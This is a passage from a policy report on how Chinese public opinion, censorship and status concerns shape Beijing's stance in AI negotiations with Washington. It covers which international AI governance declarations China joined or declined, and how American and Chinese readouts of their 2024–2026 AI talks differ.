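Yue also analysed more than 500,000 Weibo posts about the trade war from 2018. Talk of negotiation and compromise became more common during the first round of talks and again before Xi and Trump met in December. The share of angry posts about American bullying never rose above its initial level. Censors may have removed some angry posts, and official rhetoric softened over the same months, so the posts are weaker evidence than the surveys.

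These results may understate how unpopular a cap on computing power would be among people who noticed it. In the trade war, refusing American demands hurt the economy, so people worried about their jobs had a reason to favour a concession. A cap could itself hurt the economy, so growth and national reputation would both be reasons to refuse, unless Washington offered something valuable in return, such as lower tariffs. But far fewer people would notice a cap than a tariff, because a limit on the size of training runs would mean little to anyone outside the industry, at least until someone presented it to them as a surrender.

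### How pressure changes opinion of what Washington wants

American pressure can also reduce public support for a policy. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan 2022) reports three surveys of roughly 3,000 people each, in which some respondents were reminded that the United States had raised trade barriers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the reminder lowered support for open trade by about 0.7 points in April 2019, by about the same amount that summer, and by 0.9 points in 2021. In the first survey, it raised the share who wanted more protection from 13 to 26 percent.

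In a similar test in the first two surveys, people reminded of American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. This is the experiment closest to the AI talks, although cooperating with a company is different from accepting a limit alongside a rival government.

Real events seem to have had a larger effect than the reminders. Between the first two surveys, Washington raised tariffs and put Huawei on the Entity List, and support for open trade fell by about two points among people who received no reminder. The surveys reached different people, so something else may have contributed, but Steinberg and Tan found that neither the make-up of the samples nor changes in propaganda explained the fall.

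Steinberg and Tan estimate that the wish to retaliate against Washington explains only a small part of the lost support for trade, and that people also became less willing to trade with other countries. If the same is true of AI, American chip controls could also make Chinese citizens more suspicious of a proposal from Europe or the United Nations. Existing commitments reduced the loss, however. Support for trade recovered by 0.4 points when respondents also read that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules.

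Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, tested why pressure backfires by asking Chinese internet users about American threats over China's exchange rate. The evidence pointed more to a change in people's beliefs about who would gain from a new currency policy than to offended national pride. Respondents apparently took Washington's insistence as a sign that the policy was probably good for the United States.

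That makes it harder to tell whether opposition to an AI limit comes from pride or from doubts about the limit itself. If Chinese citizens use a proposal's sponsor as a clue to its content, the same cap could gain support if Brazil proposed it instead of the United States, even if nobody had felt humiliated by the American proposal. This applies less to officials, who can read the terms and work out how a cap would affect Chinese developers.

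### Justifications that make retreat easier

Chinese leaders can reduce disapproval by choosing how they explain a retreat. In 2015 Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents with a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested several explanations for making concessions. Four increased approval:

- China would use economic sanctions instead of force.
- China is a peaceful nation.
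- Conflict would harm China's development.
- The United Nations had offered to mediate.

The exception was an American military threat, which could make respondents more hostile and make it harder to retreat. A government that wants to give way should therefore avoid talking about American pressure, and American officials who want that outcome should not boast about the pressure they applied.

Other research also suggests that economic arguments persuade people. *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) reported a survey by Andrew Chubb in which support for sending troops to two disputed island groups fell by 13 and 14 points when the question mentioned possible harm to China's economy. Weiss and Dafoe found that the government won more approval if it presented restraint as a route to later success. Reminding people of a shared history of foreign injustice also increased approval.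 A speech about the century of humiliation could therefore help Xi defend an agreement, at least if he presented the deal as the patient choice of a country that had become strong.

Such explanations might work less well in practice. Respondents in an experiment usually hear one explanation and rate the government straight away. In real life, people might also hear the White House claim victory, or read a popular blogger who calls the deal a sell-out.

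### What Chinese people say about AI

Polls on AI find Chinese respondents unusually optimistic. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Edelman, a public relations company, found in 2025 that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. People who like a technology may see less reason to limit it, but they may also assume that their government is already keeping it safe.

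At least one Chinese survey has asked about limiting AI development. After the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, a centre led by Zeng Yi, who had signed it, surveyed 566 people in China online about the proposal. About 27 percent supported the pause, while around 90 percent wanted ethics, safety and governance rules for large models. The sample was small, and respondents probably cared more about AI ethics than most people. Even so, the gap suggests that rules on how companies use AI are much more popular than stopping development. Beijing has so far taken roughly the same position, regulating companies' use of AI while allowing development to continue.

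The letter's organisers were American, but Washington was not demanding a pause. A better test for the AI talks would describe the same cap to every respondent and vary who had proposed it, whether it also bound American companies, and whether the United States had just tightened its chip controls. Researchers have already run similar experiments on tariffs and military disputes, so they would mainly need a new scenario, along with approval to ask about it in China.

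### Online posters, internet users and the public

Chinese nationalism may not be rising as fast as it appears online. In *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?* (2016/17), Alastair Iain Johnston used surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015 and found that most measures of nationalism had levelled off or fallen since about 2009. Young people were less nationalistic than their elders. However, Beijing is not typical of China, and the surveys end before the trade war.

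*How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (Weiss 2019) examined what people wanted the government to do, rather than how strongly they identified with the nation. Across five surveys, Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and younger people may have been more hawkish than older ones. Both studies could be right about the young, since someone can think China is far from perfect and still want a bigger navy.

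Weiss also found that internet users and elites were more hawkish than the general public, so experiments on internet users may overstate how much ordinary people would object to a concession. The elite result is more worrying for Xi, because a hostile official can do him more harm than a hostile internet user. In Li and Chen's experiment, however, an empty threat increased disapproval by only 6 points among party members, compared with 11 among everyone else. Most of the party's roughly 100 million members have no influence on foreign policy, so this is weak evidence of how the Politburo would react.

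Online samples are also younger, richer and better educated than the population as a whole. Steinberg and Tan found that age, income and education made almost no difference to how people responded. That is reassuring about samples of internet users in general, but most users rarely post about politics, and those who do are likely to have stronger opinions.

Fear also affects the answers. Carter, Carter and Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent in a list experiment, which asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell what any one person thinks of the sensitive statement.

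A nationalist who thinks Xi is too soft on Washington may not say so in a survey. Random assignment does not fully solve this problem, because if people in both groups hide some of their disapproval, the measured difference between the groups will probably also be too small. People do seem more willing to criticize the government when the scenario is hypothetical. In Li and Chen's first two surveys, about 41 percent of respondents disapproved of what the government had done.

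### What censors delete and what they leave

Unlike surveys of the public, censorship data show what officials worry about. In research published in 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors left up much harsh criticism of the government. They concentrated on deleting posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, whether the posts supported the government or attacked it.

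If censors treated an AI agreement the same way, they might tolerate complaints that Xi had been weak but remove any call to gather outside the American embassy. Criticism could then appear online without Beijing having encouraged it, and people might be discontented even if nobody protested. But the posts date from before Xi took power, and he has since tightened control of the internet.

In 2017 the same researchers published a study of about 43,000 posts that government workers had written on instruction, which they found in leaked emails from a district propaganda office in southern China. From these they estimated that the government fabricated some 448 million posts a year. Most of the leaked posts cheered for China or changed the subject, and hardly any taunted foreign countries. One district may not represent all of China, but this counts against the idea that officials write much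 of the online nationalism themselves. If Beijing stirs up anger, it more likely does so through news coverage and selective censorship.

Christopher Cairns and Allen Carlson (2016) studied Weibo during the 2012 dispute with Japan over the islands that China calls Diaoyu and Japan calls Senkaku. They found that users criticised their own government as well as Japan. Censorship was much lighter at some points in the crisis than at others, so officials could have deleted more than they did.

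### Telling a government that follows from one that leads

Scholars disagree about what this leniency means. The Asan Forum sets out the two main positions. On one view popular nationalism drives policy, because leaders want to be popular and the commercial media profit from patriotic stories. On the other, the propaganda authorities manipulate opinion as a tool of policy. The two views lead to different expectations about what researchers should observe:

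| Evidence | If Beijing follows nationalists | If Beijing switches them on and off |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Anger spreads before officials take a hard line | Anger spreads after official media raise the subject |
| Censorship | Censors fail to calm people, and policy hardens | Censors relax when Beijing wants leverage and tighten when it wants a deal |
| Change of policy | Leaders drop a deal they wanted | Opinion softens soon after official language does |

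Censorship data is the least conclusive of the three kinds of evidence. A government that feared nationalists might let them complain to release pressure, and might silence them before signing an agreement. A government that was merely using them would do the same, so the pattern Cairns and Carlson found fits either view. Timing is more informative when Beijing did not choose the event. If people were furious about an American chip rule before any official had commented, Beijing could hardly have started the anger, though it would still have to decide whether to let it spread.

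Beijing also has reasons to draw attention to a dispute. Chubb and Wang (2023), in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs*, list four, which they regard as complementary: to mobilise supporters, threaten foreigners, pacify the public and distract it from other problems. A noisy campaign about an American insult may therefore be meant to prepare the public for a fight or to keep it satisfied while diplomats quietly settle.

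Many governments now routinely monitor what Chinese internet users say about their countries, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. Beijing therefore has an incentive to leave some angry posts online during a negotiation, even if the posts don't worry its leaders.

### DeepSeek and the summits of 2026

In January 2025 nationalist feeling about AI took the form of pride. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on sale and that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement that could change the nation's destiny. Users also shared a modest reply attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which turned out to be fake.

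Famous posts like Feng's do not show what most people thought. Lists of trending topics are not much better evidence, because they partly reflect what the platforms and their regulators choose to promote. It is also unclear how such pride would affect support for an AI agreement. Someone who had just seen a Chinese company drive down American share prices might think that China could now negotiate as an equal, or that it would be foolish to accept a limit when it was catching up. Researchers could test the effect by reminding half of a sample about DeepSeek before asking everyone about the same mutual cap.

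The experiments and censorship studies all use data from before the Trump–Xi summits of 2026. The Shenzhen summit would be worth studying with the methods King and his colleagues used. Beijing did not choose the date of the chip rule that came just before it, so first-day complaints would give some idea of how angry people were before officials responded. If censors then began deleting those complaints just before the meeting, Beijing was probably protecting the summit. If there were few complaints to delete, most people were not very interested in chip rules, and Xi had less to fear from the public than his diplomats might suggest.

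### How tightly public opinion binds Beijing

The evidence does not support the strong version of either position. Respondents consistently preferred a government that stood up to Washington, even in anonymous online surveys where they had nothing to gain by saying so. But they also accepted vague threats that the government did not act on, and several kinds of excuse. Leaders appear to use this freedom. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, argues that over three decades China has tended to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risked a major conflict.

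Confrontation does not seem to win the government much support at home either. Yue compared surveys from before and after the 2012 island dispute and the trade war broke out. Hostility to foreigners rose moderately, but general support for the government did not change.

On a middle view, leaders are bound mostly by what they have already said. The experiments on military disputes support this, since explicit threats and talk of provocation both made inaction more unpopular. Yue's trade war experiment supports it less well, because people disliked a concession to American tariffs about as much whether or not the government had first promised to resist. Giving in to economic pressure from Washington may be unpopular in itself, in which case careful language beforehand would protect Xi less than the military experiments suggest.

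A half-point change on a five-point scale or a 12-point rise in disapproval is unlikely to threaten a leader who faces no election. When Li and Chen asked people who disapproved what they would do, 52 percent said they would forward posts online, 23 percent said they would write their own, and 24 percent said they would do nothing. Censors can delete posts but would find it harder to deal with street protests, which the survey did not offer as an answer.

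## Which AI governance initiatives China writes, joins and declines

China joined five of the eleven prominent texts on AI that other governments have sponsored since February 2023. When Beijing leaves an international declaration on AI unsigned, it makes more sense to ask whether it disliked the sponsor or the content than whether it feared the public's reaction. Such declarations are rarely binding and most attract little news coverage, so few people in China would notice if their government signed one, and fewer would protest.

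### What China writes

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General within a week, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows. Under the initiative, all countries would have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, but doesn't mention the United States or chips.

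The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) also includes substantial safety provisions. It proposes testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control, and building them so that people can review, monitor and trace them. It supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, much milder language than Beijing's complaint about exclusive groups. Beijing apparently accepted the softer wording to win wide support, including Washington's.

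Premier Li Qiang published an action plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates in Shanghai, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly". The proposal did not win formal approval that year. When China revived it in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

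On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a global AI co-operation body, which will have its headquarters there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

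By 9 November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. It was not yet running. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Its stated objectives include wider access to AI and "safe, ethical" use, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Neither Guo's description nor these objectives suggest that members would have to limit what they build.

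### What other governments write

The table covers texts on AI in general and on its military uses. "Joined" means that a government signed, endorsed or co-sponsored the text.

| Date | Text and main sponsors | China | United States | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Hague call on military AI (Netherlands, South Korea) | Joined | Joined | Responsible use and more discussion |
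| Feb 2023 | Declaration on military AI (United States) | Stayed out | Sponsor | Ten measures for armed forces |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (Britain) | Joined | Joined | Shared research on the risks of powerful models |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI (United States) | Joined | Sponsor | Trustworthy AI and narrower digital divides |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement (South Korea, Britain) | Stayed out | Joined | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
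| Sept 2024 | Seoul blueprint on military AI (South Korea, Netherlands) | Stayed out | Joined | Specific safeguards, including human control in nuclear decisions |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement (France, India) | Joined | Stayed out | Open, inclusive and safe AI |
| Feb 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI (Spain) | Stayed out | Stayed out | Testing and human responsibility |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration (India) | Joined | Joined | Voluntary cooperation and wider access |
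| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (Norway, Finland) | Stayed out | Stayed out | Mandatory testing and a possible verification body |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration (France and eight others) | Stayed out | Stayed out | Outside evaluation, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms |

China may be absent from an initiative because it declined to join or because nobody asked it to. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that China attended the military AI summit in Seoul but did not support its blueprint, which about 60 countries endorsed. The September 2026 call was open for any leader to endorse. It is less clear whether anyone asked China to sign the Paris Declaration two months later. Chinese officials seldom explain why they did not sign an initiative, so their reasons have to be inferred.

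### What China joined

China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in November 2023. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Beijing's signature was striking because Chinese party documents then rarely described AI risks in such terms, but the declaration left each government to decide how to respond to them.

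In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Washington then co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in July. Each government could treat this as an exchange between equals. Both resolutions also left out military AI, the subject on which the two governments had most to lose.

The Paris statement of February 2025 gave Beijing a chance to look more cooperative than Washington. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement required little of its signatories, as did the New Delhi declaration a year later, which both China and the United States joined.

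China's most informative choice in this group was to join a call on military AI but not the American declaration presented at the same summit. The summit, the first on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), was held in The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states agreed to the joint call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. By November, 45 countries had joined the American declaration, many of them American partners and allies. The South China Morning Post described China as "notably absent".

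China joined a Dutch and South Korean text on military AI and declined an American one launched at the same meeting. A dislike of following an American lead would explain this choice, but so would a reluctance to commit its army to anything. The American declaration contained ten measures for armed forces to adopt, while the text published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) mostly invited further discussion and mentioned the interests of developing countries.

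### What China left unsigned

The next summit on military AI helps show whether China responds to a text's sponsors or to its content. South Korea and the Netherlands were again the main organisers in September 2024, but the Seoul blueprint was more specific than the Hague call, and this time China did not endorse the text. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

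Signing at A Coruña would hardly have aligned China with the West. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Pakistan, one of Beijing's closest partners and a founder of its new AI organisation, among 45 states. Relations between China and the United States only partly explain the poor turnout, as some governments hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

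Beijing has been particularly inconsistent on human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2024 it did not join the Seoul blueprint, which supported human control. Two months later Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed the principle. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS. The A Coruña declaration omitted the nuclear issue, and China still did not endorse it.

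In this case Beijing accepted a principle with Washington that it would not endorse with a larger group of countries. This does not fit well with the idea that Beijing objects above all to American sponsorship. It may have accepted because the sentence Xi agreed with Biden was short and bound both countries, while the other texts covered much more. Another possible reason is that Xi enjoyed settling a nuclear matter with an American president as an equal, in which case his concern for status drew him towards the agreement.

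On civilian AI, Chinese officials attended the ministers' session of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 but did not sign the statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign separate safety commitments for developers there. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made fairly similar promises through a Chinese industry association. Companies evidently found it easier to sign commitments with a Chinese title, although more may have signed only because more were present.

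The Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026 came closer to a capability limit. It asked companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release. It also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, still without China or the United States, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

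China could have endorsed this call without yielding to American pressure, because Washington had not endorsed it either. An endorsement would have embarrassed Washington, as the Paris statement had. Beijing may have been wary of verification, or it may have seen no reason to support strict rules that the United States had not accepted. Either reason would be an objection to the terms rather than to appearing to yield.

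### Equal rights, exclusive groups, the UN and safety duties

Beijing does not insist on its own wording before joining an initiative. The texts it has joined tend to mention wider access to AI or benefits for developing countries, instead of equal rights to develop it. The September 2026 call included a similar phrase, that governments should strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Its signatories included Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which would be hard to portray as a Western group. Kazakhstan had helped found the Shanghai organisation two months earlier.

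The complaint about exclusive groups applies much better to the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries, including India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed in November 2026. Its purpose is to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The National published that article on 16 November, the day the Commerce Department filed its rule on renting computing power. The declaration is not in the table because it concerns protecting technology more than governing its risks, and China was unlikely to sign it.

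China consistently supports the UN, but that does not explain all its choices. It signed at Bletchley and in Paris, though neither was a UN meeting, and it did not back the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The September 2026 call also proposed building an institution through UN member states, which is close to what Xi's initiative had supported three years earlier. The call's main addition was that the institution should be able to verify what states and companies did.

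The safety duties differ in the same way. Xi's initiative and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) both call for developers to test their systems and for humans to keep control of them. But under the Paris text, developers also promise to disclose what their models can do, support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate, and maintain ways of shutting a model down even during training. Governments and companies would also share information about serious incidents. Xi's initiative does not specify who would carry out the tests, so China could meet its terms with Chinese evaluators alone.

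Beijing had already agreed with Washington in September to create an incident channel, so it presumably did not object in principle to warning foreigners about accidents. Sharing warnings with one government, on terms the two had negotiated, would have been easier for Beijing than accepting a duty to warn as part of a package that included outside evaluation.

### Whether the bilateral dialogue follows an American model

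On 28 September 2026, soon after China and the United States agreed to their AI dialogue, a reporter suggested to Guo that a bilateral mechanism was closer to the model Washington advocated, and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo replied that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, which he linked to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

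Guo did not say whether the model was American. His answer let Beijing keep the dialogue while denying that it had replaced the UN. It sounds like the answer of a government reluctant to appear to have adopted someone else's plan, but Guo may simply have repeated Beijing's usual position. Chinese diplomats had recommended the UN in The Hague more than three years earlier, and Beijing had backed a UN-led framework earlier that September, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026).

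In state media, Global Times included the reporter's suggestion that the dialogue followed an American model, while Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) mentioned only the reporter's other question, whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global governance. An editor might have cut the suggestion for length, but the cut also avoided giving readers the idea that Beijing had followed Washington.

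On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than Guo. He told two American visitors that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI well, and that he wanted to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang did not say whether these rules would then go to the UN. If they did not, many smaller countries could repeat China's 1963 complaint that a few powers were deciding matters for everyone.

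Three days later the foreign ministry was asked about a Chinese progress report on AI capacity-building. Guo invited more countries to join the Shanghai organisation and called AI a "litmus test" for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Beijing wants to negotiate with Washington as one of two leading AI powers and also to speak for countries that neither power consults. An agreement that looked American-designed would harm its standing in both roles, but one that the two governments presented jointly and then took to the UN might help.

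### Which explanation fits the record

Three explanations for China's choices can be turned into rough predictions about the eleven texts in the table.

| Explanation | Prediction | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status: Beijing avoids following Washington | Joins unless Washington wrote the text | 5 | 6 |
| Influence among developing countries | Joins if the text appeals to many of them | 7 | 4 |
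| Content | Joins if the text asks for little | 10 | 1 |

Concern about American authorship explains China's choices least well. Washington wrote two of the texts, and China declined the military declaration but co-sponsored the UN resolution. China joined only four of the nine texts that Washington did not write. However, Washington negotiated the UN resolution with other members for months, so the military declaration is the only text it wrote more or less alone, and one refusal is too little evidence to establish how Beijing generally responds to such texts.

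A broader version of the status explanation is that Beijing dislikes signing anything it did not help draft. This could account for most of the refusals, including the three in 2026, but outsiders seldom know whom the drafters consulted.

The pursuit of influence explains China's choices better. It correctly predicts that China would join the UN resolution and the Paris and New Delhi texts, and it explains very well why China's own proposals offer so much to poorer countries. But it wrongly predicts that China would join the Seoul ministerial statement, the Seoul blueprint, the A Coruña declaration and the September 2026 call, all of which had African signatories and were open to China.

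The content of the texts is the explanation that fits best. Only the A Coruña declaration counts against it, because China declined that text even though it was weaker than its advocates wanted. The score probably overstates the fit, though, because it is easy to judge a text demanding after learning that China refused it. Bletchley is a borderline case, since it gave developers of the most powerful models a particular responsibility to test them. If that counted as a serious demand, the score would fall to 9 out of 11. The explanations also overlap, because texts with few demands attract more developing countries.

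The Shanghai organisation could provide a better test once it is running. If its members adopted pre-release testing or risk thresholds like those in the texts China declined, and Beijing accepted them, it would be reasonable to conclude that the sponsor of those texts had mattered. If the organisation offered training and cheap models but avoided such duties, it would seem more likely that China had objected to the texts' content.

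### What signatures leave unknown

China joined the Hague call in 2023, but that does not show whether it has changed its behaviour, because the call contained no way for foreigners to check how the Chinese armed forces use AI. China's missile promises of the 1990s are a reason for caution. They were more specific than anything in the Hague call, yet Chinese companies kept supplying Pakistan.

A text that China has not signed can be equally misleading about its domestic rules. Beijing already requires security assessments for generative AI services, which are a form of the mandatory testing proposed in the September 2026 call. The assessments may focus more on politically unwelcome answers than on dangerous abilities, and foreign evaluators have no part in them. But a Chinese company may still face more compulsory testing at home than a competitor in a country that signed.

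Published results would be better evidence than either. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so outsiders will eventually see which of them have done so. China could publish results in the same format without signing the declaration.

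## What American and Chinese accounts of their AI talks say

After talks on AI, Beijing and Washington usually publish separate summaries, or readouts, of what was said and agreed. Each government chooses what to include, so its readout tends to give more space to what it obtained than to what it gave up. If Chinese leaders fear appearing to yield, their readouts should leave out commitments that Washington announces. That has happened at least twice since September 2026. But Beijing has also published commitments it made jointly with an American president, and after one summit it was the White House that left AI out.

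| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Busan, October 2025 | No mention of cooperation on AI | Xi named AI as an area for cooperation |
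| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump said they discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" | No announcement of agreed guardrails |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue, an incident channel and an agreement to use that term | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep humans in military decisions | Xi wanted coordination on risks, and AI always under human control |

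### Geneva, Lima and Busan

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks in California. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Both governments called the talks constructive, but each mentioned only its own complaint. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions.

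The two governments disagreed, and both openly said so. Beijing also used its readout to tell people at home that its diplomats had complained in Geneva, which is an easy way to make talking to Washington look firm. No second round took place before Biden left office.

In Lima that November, both governments recorded in nearly the same terms that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Beijing was therefore willing to publish a commitment about its own armed forces that Xi had made with an American president, only four months after suspending nuclear arms control talks. The commitment was easy to make because neither country had shown any sign of planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

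When Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, according to the Chinese readout. The White House fact sheet covered soybeans, fentanyl and rare earths but not cooperation on AI, probably because Washington wanted to publicise what it had gained on trade. A similar omission by Beijing might also have a reason other than embarrassment.

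### The Beijing summit of May 2026

MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported during Trump's visit to Beijing that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. On the flight home, Trump described something much looser, telling reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

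MLex, a news service that covers regulation, may have heard of a private understanding, but if so, there is little evidence of it. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted in September that the two governments had signed nothing on guardrails in May. At the time, The Next Web took Trump's remarks as a signal that AI was on the agenda, not as a policy announcement.

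The Trump-Xi summit in Beijing helped set up regular talks, and the two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment there. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the start of institution-building one of the summit's most important and least noticed results. The two governments held their first AI dialogue four months later, alongside trade talks.

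### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments' accounts of the September summit in Washington matched more closely than any since Lima. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and Xinhua issued China's version about six hours later. As Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, the American text announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) contains the same points apart from the name, with the next round "in November".

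*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A change of name would not affect what Chinese companies could build, so almost all that was at stake was appearances. This makes the announcement an unusually clean test of how Beijing responds when Washington says publicly that China has given way.

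Beijing did not deny the claim. On 26 September the foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's new name and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But Chinese texts kept using "AI". In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi talks about artificial intelligence, while Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence".

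The two governments used different names for the same dialogue. This suggests that Beijing avoids visibly adopting American language even when the choice has no practical effect, and that the problem is easy to solve by letting each side use its own name. Habit could also explain the Chinese name. Chinese ministries have used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in laws, plans and speeches for years, and would have had little reason to replace it because an American president disliked the word "artificial".

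Each government also tends to report that the other agrees with it. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the talks on 24 September, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares these words with what Trump had posted online hours before the meeting. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the US Department of Justice. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning.

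Both accounts may be accurate, since Trump could support a dialogue while opposing new rules. But the Chinese version alone makes him seem far keener on AI safety than he sounded in public. Chinese readouts give similar prominence to American statements on Taiwan. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Trump says the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, which is what Beijing most wants to hear from an American president.

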